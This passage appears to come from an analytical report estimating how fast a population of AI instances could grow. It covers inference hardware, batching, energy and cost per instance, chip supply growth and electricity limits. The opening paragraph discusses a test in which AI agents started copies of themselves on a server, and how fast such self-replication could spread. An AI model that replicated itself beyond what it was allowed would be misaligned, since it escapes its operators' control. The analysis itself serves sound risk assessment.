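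Such a test can show that an agent is able to start a copy when a suitable machine is free, but not how fast a population of agents would grow. Pan and colleagues gave their smaller models 40 minutes per attempt. If every attempt took that long and succeeded, and each agent needed only one chip, one agent would become eight in two hours and fill the server. The next doubling would require eight more chips. Pan and colleagues consider a copy more dangerous because it could replicate in turn, but their trials ended with the first copy.

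### Programs that pay for their own copies

Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in computers, have built simulations in which running and copying use the same limited supply of energy. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) started with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each. In every round, each program receives 24 units of energy and meets another program. Each instruction uses one unit, whatever it does. A program's chance of carrying out the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy, so the program with more energy also runs faster.

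The simulation has no command for reproduction, so a program reproduces only when its instructions copy its code over its partner's. Programs that do this emerged from the random bytes, and an efficient one needs as few as 11 bytes. In the researchers' simplified account, copying uses 11 of the 24 units and leaves 13 to save for later rounds.

Jha and colleagues also included an instruction that lets a program steal energy from its partner, with a fifth of the stolen energy wasted. In the simplified account, if each theft takes 16 units, a program that steals from one that doesn't gains 25.8 units in the round, while its victim loses 3. If both steal, each gains 9.8, compared with 13 if neither does. A program therefore gains more in any single round by stealing, whatever its partner does, yet stealing stayed rare in the main experiments. Jha and colleagues argue that heavy stealers use up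 energy the pair needs to finish copying. That can't be the whole explanation, because in another set of runs stealers made up about 8 percent of the population when each theft took 24 units but 30 percent when it took 64. A simpler model in the same paper suggests that the outcome also depends on whether copying comes before or after the programs interact.

The energy supply limits the population whether its members steal or not. The programs together receive about 393,000 units per round, so in the long run they can't average more than that many instructions per round, however efficiently they copy. The number of programs is also fixed, and each new copy replaces an existing program. This is closer to AI instances sharing a fixed stock of chips than to bacteria in fresh broth, because a successful program spreads by displacing others and adds nothing to the supply.

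In one version of the simulation, programs could earn extra energy by doing simple sums, and they did more of them when free energy was scarce. Similarly, an AI system that earned money to rent chips could get a larger share of the existing hardware, but more hardware would exist only if somebody used the money to build it.

Hintze gave each tiny language model in a population of 100 a limit of 40 trillion FLOP. Training the first model used 15.6 trillion, and each offspring used another trillion, so it could produce 24 offspring. The share of a model's offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 percent at the start to 92 percent after 16 generations of selection.

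In a separate lineage, Hintze selected for copies that were accurate and took little compute. The compute per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 trillion FLOP to 2.6 billion. The models lost their attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it, but could still output their program from memory. In another population, selected for speed alone, a mutant that barely trained its model became the parent of almost the entire next generation. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out.

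A fixed amount of computing can support more copies if each one needs less of it. But the models in the lineage that needed less computing could lose so much only because they were selected solely for copying themselves. An AI model that has to do useful work needs most of what they lost.

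## Engineering models of what one running instance uses

Many instances can share one loaded copy of the weights, so the hardware each one needs (h in the limit H/h) depends heavily on how many run together.

### Prefill, decode and batching

An instance works in two stages. In the first, prefill, the chips process the input, such as a question and accompanying documents. The whole input is available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel. For every token, each layer of the model computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers used to process later tokens. The chips store these in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid computing them again.

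During decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For each token, the chips read the weights and the instance's KV cache from memory, do fairly little arithmetic with them, and add a new key and value to the cache.

When chips run a single instance, fetching the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic, so their arithmetic units are mostly idle. Batching puts these units to use by fetching the weights once and applying them to the next token of every instance in the batch. Each instance still needs its own KV cache.

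Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the energy saving in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, using a server with two chips and a model of 27 billion weights. As requests rose from one to 16 a second, the server's output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second, but its power draw rose only from 1,185 to 1,375 watts, so the energy per token fell from 2.96 joules to 0.92.

A coding agent running alone on the same server used 58 joules per token, 63 times as much as the busy server. No other instances shared the weights, the agent's context kept growing, and the chips were nearly idle whenever it ran a test or searched through files. The server still drew about 1,400 watts on average.

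### Epoch AI's model of a 72-chip rack

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, models the same trade-off for a much larger machine. It estimates how fast a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that work closely together, could run Kimi K2.6. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of chip memory, can read 576 terabytes a second from that memory, and can perform 7.2 × 10¹⁷ four-bit operations a second.

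Like Kimi K2, Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. In total, it uses about 32 billion weights per token.

The model rests on one simplification. Chips can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so a stage takes as long as the slower of the two:

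time = max(FLOP needed / FLOP/s, bytes moved / bytes per second).

The arithmetic for one token has two parts:

FLOP for the weights = 2 × N

FLOP for attention = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

N is the number of weights in use, and each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. In the attention formula, d_k and d_v are the lengths of a key and a value, and heads are attention calculations that run in parallel within each layer. Kimi K2.6 stores its keys and values in compressed form. This makes the cache much smaller but multiplies the attention arithmetic during decode by three or four.

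Epoch AI's main example is a batch of B instances, each handling a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. In prefill, computing with the weights takes 2 × 32 billion × 8,000 FLOP per instance, or about 0.7 milliseconds of the rack's time. Attention brings this to about 1 millisecond per instance, or about B milliseconds for the whole batch. Moving the data takes only about 0.9 milliseconds, because the chips read the weights once for all the input tokens.

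In decode, the rack has to read the weights again for every step, along with an average of about 0.28 gigabytes of KV cache per instance:

time per step = (500 GB + 0.28 GB × B) / 576 TB per second.

A thousand steps take 868 + 0.5B milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.5B.

So prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy and decode keeps the memory busy. Operators exploit this by running prefill for the next batch while the current one is in decode, a technique called chunked prefill. The time for a full cycle is then the larger of the total arithmetic and the total data movement:

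cycle time ≈ max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds.

In one cycle, every instance gets its 1,000 tokens.

| Instances | Cycle (ms) | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 10 | 874 | 11,400 | 1,144 |
| 20 | 879 | 22,800 | 1,138 |
| 100 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 870 | 1,305 | 667,000 | 766 |
| 1,740 | 2,610 | 667,000 | 383 |

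Going from 10 instances to 20 doubles the output and slows the original ten by about half a percent. The added instances take little extra time because the rack has to read those 500 gigabytes whether it runs 10 instances or 20.

At about 870 instances the rack is saturated, because the arithmetic takes as long as moving the data. Each further instance adds 1.5 milliseconds to every instance's cycle without increasing total output. With 1,740 instances, each runs at half the speed it did at 870.

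The formula is too simple for small batches of a mixture-of-experts model. Ten instances don't use all the experts, so the rack needn't read all the weights, and each extra instance brings a few more experts into use. Epoch AI's fuller calculation includes this effect, which matters up to about 100 instances. Measurements still support the main point. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports tests of the preceding version of the model, which has the same basic design. When the number of simultaneous requests rose from four to eight, each ran 8 percent slower and the output per chip rose by 82 percent. (SemiAnalysis is a research firm that covers the chip industry.)

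Operators can also use speculative decoding to generate more tokens each time the weights are read. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step, keeping those that match what it would have written. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed at a given batch size and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. It helps only while memory is the bottleneck, and the arithmetic units saturate at a smaller batch size because checking the drafts uses their idle capacity.

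### Longer contexts

With 25,000 input tokens instead of 8,000, saturation occurs at about 130 instances. Each token attends to all the tokens before it, so the attention arithmetic in prefill grows with the square of the input's length, while the cache that the rack has to read grows only in proportion to that length. The arithmetic therefore takes as long as the data movement with far fewer instances running.

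Total output also falls as inputs get longer. In Epoch AI's final estimates, all racks of this type and its successor, the GB300, together produce 30 percent as many output tokens when requests have 25,000 input tokens as when they have 8,000. At 128,000 input tokens, they produce 2.5 percent as many.

Long contexts also take up more memory. Epoch AI's figures imply about 35 kilobytes of cache per token, or roughly 0.3 gigabytes for an instance with a 9,000-token context and 4.5 gigabytes for one with a 129,000-token context. After loading the weights, the rack has 12.9 terabytes left, enough for about 41,000 instances with the shorter context but fewer than 3,000 with the longer one.

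The estimates for long inputs are probably too pessimistic for agents, because Epoch AI assumes that the rack processes the whole input afresh for every 1,000 tokens of output. A coding agent uses nearly the same context on each turn. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays real coding sessions of up to 200 turns, with a mean input of about 27,000 tokens. Systems in this test may keep an agent's KV cache between turns, in which case they need prefill only for the new tokens.

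Kept caches take up memory, though, even while an agent waits for a program to finish. One remedy is to move idle caches to cheaper memory outside the chips. Nvidia's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* combines this with speculative decoding, separate chips for prefill and decode, and sending each request to chips that already hold its cache. With contexts of about 200,000 tokens, the combination produced roughly three times as much output per chip. Nvidia sells the chips and so has an interest in the result, but the gain is plausible given how much repeated work the caches save.

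### Checking the model against real runs

Chips don't reach the speeds on their specification sheets, and they lose time passing data to one another. Epoch AI therefore added three corrections to its model and chose the values that best fit 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5 from SemiAnalysis's public collection. In the best fit, arithmetic ran at 65 percent of its rated speed and memory at 30 percent, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step.

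These corrections lowered the rack's estimated output for the 8,000-token case to 400,000 tokens a second. The uncorrected figure, including speculative decoding, was 610,000 or 640,000 (the article gives both). The arithmetic correction alone would cause about the same drop, because arithmetic speed limits output once the rack is saturated.

The corrections matter far more for small batches. In the simple formula without speculative decoding, they lengthen the cycle for ten instances from 0.87 seconds to about 7.9, so each instance gets about 126 tokens a second instead of 1,144. In SemiAnalysis's tests, eight simultaneous requests ran at 129 tokens a second each. This shows that the speeds in the table above are idealized, though it isn't an independent check, since the corrections came from the same collection of benchmarks. Adding ten more instances would still lengthen the corrected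 cycle by only 0.2 percent. The fixed delay also raises the number of instances at which the rack saturates, so the figure of 870 is idealized too.

Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 output tokens a second may be too high. SemiAnalysis's best run in April 2026 reached about 12,600 tokens a second per chip, counting both input and output. The run had 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, so a ninth of the total was output. That makes about 100,000 output tokens a second for 72 chips, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. Part of the difference arises because the run did not use speculative decoding. Epoch AI also notes that its largest test runs used substantially less than a full rack, so its estimate extrapolates beyond the data. A value between 100,000 and 400,000 seems reasonable for that spring's software.

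It is harder to say how far this applies to closed models such as GPT or Claude, because their developers don't publish the models' size or design. Epoch AI tries to infer running costs from prices. GPT-5.5's price per output token is 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin while Kimi's price is close to cost. If those guesses are right, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much per output token to run.

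Open models have also grown. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) calculate that these weights take up nearly 1,500 gigabytes at about four bits each, three times as much as K2.6's. A rack running such a model has to read more data per step and has less memory left for caches.

### Energy and money per instance

A GB200 rack draws about 135 kilowatts, based on the figure of 1.87 kilowatts per chip in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*. That figure includes the chip's share of processors, networking and cooling. Supermicro, which builds these racks, lists an operating power of 125 to 135 kilowatts, and Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024) estimated 123.6 kilowatts in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*.

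Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, estimate that a GB200 NVL72 rack costs a typical large cloud company $3.1 million, or about $3.9 million with networking and storage. For the newer GB300 rack, the investors' newsletter Data Gravity, in *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), reports purchase orders at just under $5 million and a total of about $5.7 million once installed in an existing data center.

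The rack draws 135 kilowatts and produces 400,000 output tokens a second, so it uses 0.34 joules per output token, including the energy to read eight input tokens for each one written. The power and hardware cost per instance also depend on how fast each instance runs. Epoch AI assumes that 35 tokens a second is the slowest speed users would accept. At that speed, the rack could run about 11,400 instances, each using 12 watts and $340 worth of hardware.

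The table repeats the calculation for longer inputs and for measured speeds. The long-input rows assume that a GB200 rack's output falls in the same proportion as Epoch AI's totals. The rows for 64 and 141 tokens a second use results from SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T*.

| Basis | Input tokens | Speed of each instance (tokens/s) | Instances per rack | Joules per output token | Watts per instance | Capital per instance |
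|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model | 8,000 | 35 | 11,400 | 0.34 | 12 | $340 |
| Epoch AI's model | 25,000 | 35 | 3,400 | 1.1 | 39 | $1,100 |
| Epoch AI's model | 128,000 | 35 | 290 | 13.5 | 470 | $14,000 |
| SemiAnalysis's April run | 8,000 | 36 | 2,800 | 1.3 | 49 | $1,400 |
| SemiAnalysis's comparison | 8,000 | 64 | 1,100 | 1.9 | 120 | $3,500 |
| SemiAnalysis's comparison | 8,000 | 141 | 42 | 23 | 3,200 | $94,000 |

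The same rack with the same kind of model can run anywhere from 42 to 11,400 instances. Most of that range comes from how fast each instance runs. A rack can serve each instance quickly only by keeping the batch small, so few instances share each reading of the weights. A figure for the watts per AI instance therefore means little without the speed and the context length.

A different method gives a similar energy figure. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates 0.22 joules per output token for a model with 70 billion weights and 0.37 for one with 120 billion, so energy rises in proportion to size. When prompts are short, each input token takes about 1.2 times as much energy as an output token. If both relationships held for Kimi's 32 billion active weights and 8,000-token inputs, an output token and its eight input tokens would take about 1.1 joules, between the figures from Epoch AI's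 model and the April run.

All these figures assume a fully occupied rack and leave out the building, and a real instance may spend much of its time waiting. Energy per token can also mislead when requests vary in length. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, split a request's energy into a fixed amount for prefill and set-up and a further amount for each output token. With a small model and 16 requests at a time, raising the output from 10 tokens to 512 cut the energy per token from 7.46 joules to 0.72, but the batch used five times as much energy.

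For the company that owns the rack, hardware costs far more than electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for five years of continuous running would cost about $590,000, or 15 percent of the $3.9 million hardware cost. SemiAnalysis estimates the full cost of owning a GB200 at $1.86 per chip-hour. That is $134 an hour for the rack, or just over one cent an hour for each of 11,400 instances.

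Newer hardware will lower these costs, though slow instances will save less than the headline figures suggest. Ibarra and colleagues report early results for Nvidia's next rack, Vera Rubin, with gains of about five times per megawatt and per dollar. They had not verified the results, which came from a pre-production machine running an older model. At speeds up to 100 tokens a second, the cost advantage over a GB200 rack was only about 1.5 times.

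### A running cost and a construction cost

An *E. coli* cell uses energy to build another cell when it divides, whereas an AI instance uses energy to run existing hardware. An instance at 12 watts uses about 43 kilojoules in an hour without adding any chips to the 72 in its rack. Because of this difference, it is misleading to compare the 0.34 joules used for one output token with the roughly one billionth of a joule a cell uses to divide, even though the token's energy could build a few hundred million bacteria.

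A cell the size of *E. coli* uses about six quadrillionths of a watt to maintain itself, based on Lynch and Marinov's estimate. An instance uses about two quadrillion times as much, but it does entirely different work, so this ratio doesn't show which is more efficient.

Starting an instance also requires a one-off computation called prefill. For an 8,000-token input, this takes about 1.5 milliseconds of the rack's time at the corrected speed and uses about 200 joules. Prefill fills a KV cache in memory that already exists, so building a cell is more like making the chips, memory and cooling that the instance uses. Their capital cost is a rough measure of what it takes to make them.

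The $340 pays for a place on the rack that one instance after another can use, unlike the resources that go into building a cell. While the rack has spare capacity, one more instance needs little besides electricity. Once the rack is full, the company must slow down its existing instances, shorten their contexts, or buy another rack for $3.9 million.

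## Records of how fast chips, power and data centers grow

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This stock, the H in the limit H/h, had roughly tripled in a year.

### Counting the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, counts chips in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, so Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3. The unit is based on specifications and doesn't account for memory, which often limits inference.

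Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI infers the numbers. For Nvidia, it splits the company's reported AI computing revenue between chip types, using remarks from earnings reports, and divides each share by an estimated price per chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025 at about $43,000 each, for a total of $23 billion, and that these chips equal 1.37 million H100s in computing power.

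Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI's method gives estimates of 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The error of roughly 15 percent on the newer chips is small compared with the growth of a stock of chips that triples in a year.

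The estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are weaker. Epoch AI assumes in its sales table that Amazon shipped more than two million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025, but Amazon has disclosed only 1.4 million in use by early 2026. The rest may have been awaiting installation, or the estimate may be too high.

Chips must be installed before they can do any work. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it was down to weeks. But Nvidia can book a sale before the chips reach a data center, so the full delay between sale and use can be longer. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if that delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six.

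The second figure is the total sold by mid-2025, so it can also be used to estimate the total for 2026. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 over the following year. Chip makers had therefore sold roughly 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. This result is approximate because it combines two editions of the data.

### Owners and users

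Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone has about a quarter of everything sold since 2022, and its own TPUs provide about three quarters of that, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. They rent them from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five leading AI developers was using in December 2025:

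| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million probably running at the time. Much of the rest runs other companies' language models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media.

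An AI company can therefore expand by paying for new chips or by outbidding the current users of existing ones. Anthropic did the second in 2026, when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its neighbour, Colossus 2. The price is up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. The deal gave Anthropic the capacity to run many more instances without adding to the world's stock of chips.

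### One company's fleet

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity over several years. It gave the figures in gigawatts, and Epoch AI converted them to chips.

| End of year | Power (GW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917,000 |

The conversion assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips each year as Nvidia was selling shortly before. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows 1,453 watts for each installed H100, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200 uses 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, or 826 watts per H100-equivalent. A gigawatt can therefore power about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to match 1.2 million H100s.

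As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the fleet from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. At going rental prices, that gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate based on power. For the end of 2024, the two methods differ by about 30 percent.

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, doubling every 5.9 months. Its electrical power grew 9.5-fold, doubling every 7.4 months, and better chips account for the remaining factor of 1.8. About half of the fleet served OpenAI's products in 2025 and the rest did research and training, so not all of this growth went into running more instances for customers.

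OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. It internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, its power would grow 2.5-fold a year, somewhat slower than before.

### Doubling times

A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. The value of g differs among the available records because they cover different quantities and periods.

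| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold each quarter, since 2022 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Computing power sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| Total computing power sold, year to mid-2026 | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| Inference capacity for a model of fixed size | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Capacity for agents with long contexts, year to mid-2026 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| OpenAI's fleet, 2023 to 2025 | 4.1 | 5.9 |

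The first figure comes from a line that Epoch AI fitted to quarterly sales, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1. The data include a surge in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, uses only the period since 2024 and finds that sales grew 2.5-fold a year. The total stock is the sum of past sales, so if sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Its growth has already slowed from about 3-fold in 2025 to 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

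Inference capacity can grow faster than this because newer chips also have more and faster memory. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI puts growth at 3.4 for computing power and 4.1 for memory bandwidth, which is how fast chips can read their memory. It uses 3.4 for inference capacity because the slower-growing resource eventually limits it.

Li's figure of 4.6 is for agents that each have 262,000 tokens of context already cached and process about 1,000 new ones per request, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. A GB300 can handle eight times as many of these requests as an H200, an improved version of the H100, though its advantage in raw operations is much smaller. Blackwell chips such as the GB300 therefore provided 73 percent of the world's capacity for such agents in mid-2026, but only half of its raw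 computing power.

These capacities are calculated, and in a test with Kimi K3, GB300 chips achieved only about half the calculated output. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow, because the next generation, Vera Rubin, should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only 2.2. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, already less than the 4.6-fold growth of the total.

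A doubling time of 6.8 months is about 298,000 minutes. *E. coli* in rich medium doubles in 20 minutes, about 15,000 times as fast. With the other doubling times in the table, the ratio ranges from 12,000 to 20,000.

This ratio alone is a poor guide to which population expands more. A laboratory culture grows at full speed for a few hours at most before it runs short of sugar or oxygen, while AI hardware has kept up its slower growth for years. The sales in Epoch AI's table total about 90,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2022 and 3.9 million for the third quarter of 2025, an increase of more than 40-fold. *E. coli* can multiply 40-fold in under two hours, but the world's bacteria didn't increase that much between 2022 and 2025, because outside the laboratory bacteria die about as fast as they divide.

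The two doubling times also measure different things. A bacterial population doubles when it has twice as many cells of the same kind, but the number of H100-equivalents can double either because there are twice as many chips or because the same number of chips are each twice as fast. Part of the hardware trend therefore depends on engineers continuing to design better chips, whereas bacteria can multiply without any improvement to the cells.

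### What another gigawatt takes

Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. The campus's computing equipment draws over 600 megawatts, or about 871 watts per chip. The table scales this up to one gigawatt and compares it with a gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200s, using prices from Epoch AI's sales data.

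| For one gigawatt of computing equipment | Trainium2 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.15 million | 478,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 750,000 | 1.2 million |
| Price of the chips alone | $4.6 billion | $17.7 billion |

Amazon designs the Trainium itself and pays its suppliers about $4,000 per chip. A GB200 sells for about $37,000, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia spends only about $6,400 to make it. Most of the $17.7 billion is therefore Nvidia's gross margin, and the price reflects demand for the chips more than the cost of their materials and labour.

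The 478,000 GB200s would fill about 6,600 racks. At Patel and Nishball's estimate of $3.9 million per rack with networking and storage, the equipment would cost about $26 billion, not counting land, buildings, cooling plant or power lines.

At 13.4 terabytes per rack, the whole site would need about 89 million gigabytes of fast memory. Epoch AI assumes that such memory costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so the total would be $0.9 to $1.8 billion. The newer GB300 has about 100 gigabytes more per chip, so memory makers have to raise their output by half to supply the same number of chips.

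The site also needs more than a gigawatt of electricity. Epoch AI allows for a total draw of 1.1 to 1.7 times what the computing equipment uses, mainly because of cooling. The gigawatt alone, without that extra power, would supply about 800,000 average American homes.

Chip factories can supply a site of this size fairly quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 575,000 Trainium2 chips a quarter in late 2025, so the 700,000 at Project Rainier represent less than four months of supply. Nvidia sold about 890,000 Blackwell chips in the third quarter of 2025. Once installed, those chips would draw about 1.9 gigawatts, as much as OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of that year. At that rate, construction crews and power companies had to finish a gigawatt of data centers about every seven weeks for all of Nvidia's new chips to be used.

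### Shortages in 2026

Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026, updated in November). Hourly chip rental prices rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, although each generation of chips gives more computing for the money. Anthropic cut customers' quotas at busy times and encouraged them to work at other times.

Electricity may prove harder to expand than chip production. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the chips Epoch AI had counted by then needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City. Epoch AI's power figures cover only the chips' own maximum draw. It estimates that a data center needs roughly twice that in total, so those chips would need something like 20 gigawatts.

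The International Energy Agency expects the electricity use of all data centers, including those not used for AI, to rise from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030, according to the Indian news site ABP Live. The forecast implies a doubling time of about five years, and the 2030 figure equals an average draw of 108 gigawatts.

Computing capacity is growing much faster. If it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and the computing done per watt improves by a third each year, as it did in OpenAI's fleet, AI's demand for electricity will nearly double every year. Starting from 20 gigawatts, demand would pass 108 gigawatts in less than three years. Chips don't always run at full power, which would delay this somewhat. Still, by about 2029, either data centers will be using far more electricity than the agency expects or the growth in AI hardware will have slowed.

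The United States took about 78 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to ABP Live. Local opposition to data centers has also grown there. *Weekly*, a newsletter about the chip industry, quotes a New York Times report on protests in many communities, where residents fear that data centers will raise electricity prices, use up water and harm the environment. Such protests can delay a data center even when its owner has the money and the chips.

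### Demand for tokens

Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. At the end of 2025, all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40 percent of total computing power, could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token inputs. Longer inputs would have reduced this to 6 billion at 25,000 tokens and 500 million at 128,000 tokens.

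Nobody measures demand directly, so Epoch AI uses indirect measures. Google said it was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second, probably counting both input and output. The newsletter Exponential View puts the total for all providers at about 5 billion tokens a second. Both figures have been growing about tenfold a year.

Another estimate is based on heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, including about a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly allows some engineers $300 worth of tokens a day, enough to buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Just under half of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers use AI daily. If they all matched Meta's average or Apple's allowance, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

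With 25,000-token inputs, the existing chips' supply of 6 billion could meet even the higher demand figure of 4 billion. If demand grows 10-fold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand would overtake supply in less than five months starting from 4 billion, or in about three years starting from 200 million. At the longest inputs, the higher figure is already eight times the supply.

Epoch AI warns that all these substitutes are imperfect. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the tokens comes from large models and what share from small ones, or how much context lengths have changed. Prices have also changed, which affects how much people use the models. As models become more efficient, small ones can do work that used to need large ones, and tasks that used to cost too much become worthwhile.

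Another problem is that the figures for Google and for all providers count tokens the companies actually produced, so supply must have kept up with them. If output grew 10-fold while hardware capacity grew 3.4-fold, the remaining factor of about three must have come from smaller models, better software, or chips that had been idle or doing something else. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of unmet demand, and the higher rental prices and Anthropic's quotas are better evidence. The comparison does suggest that the hardware needed per token (part of h in H/h) has been falling quickly, though probably partly because people use smaller models.

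### Who does the building

A bacterium builds its own offspring, but adding to OpenAI's computing capacity takes a chain of companies. Nvidia designs the chips and other companies manufacture them. Companies like Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the servers, and a cloud company such as Microsoft or Oracle puts them in a data center and rents them to OpenAI. Google's TPUs are produced in a similar way. Broadcom handles the physical design, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips. AI models may help with some of this work, but at every step people who expect to be paid decide whether to go ahead.

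Companies pay for this growth with revenue and money from investors. Nvidia's revenue from data centers rose from $15 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $115 billion two years later. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1 percent of world output. This spending takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that lead the construction.

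AI companies that earn more can rent more chips, which gives them more to sell. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This cycle is the closest thing in the AI industry to a cell using food to make more cells, but each round of growth depends on customers finding the output worth buying and on lenders and shareholders expecting them to keep buying it.

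OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the AI chips running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which the two companies start with a 20 percent share and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world's stock of AI computing power triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the world's stock. To keep the whole stock growing 4-fold a year, spending would have to more than double every year, even though chips improve. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach at least $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

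If spending stopped rising, the stock would still grow for years, but more slowly. Suppose it grows 2.6-fold in 2026, to 52 million H100-equivalents, and spending then stays flat while chips give 30 percent more computing power per dollar each year, as they have in the past. If no chips wore out, the stock would grow by 80 percent in 2027 and 58 percent in 2028. Its doubling time would lengthen from under nine months towards two years and eight months.

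## Estimates of how many AI instances could run at once

Epoch AI estimated that the chips running OpenAI's models in 2025 had roughly the computing power of 100,000 human brains. It also estimated that they produced about as many tokens a day as 80 million people would by thinking in words for eight hours. It preferred a third estimate, that the chips could do the work of about 7 million people on tasks that AI can do.

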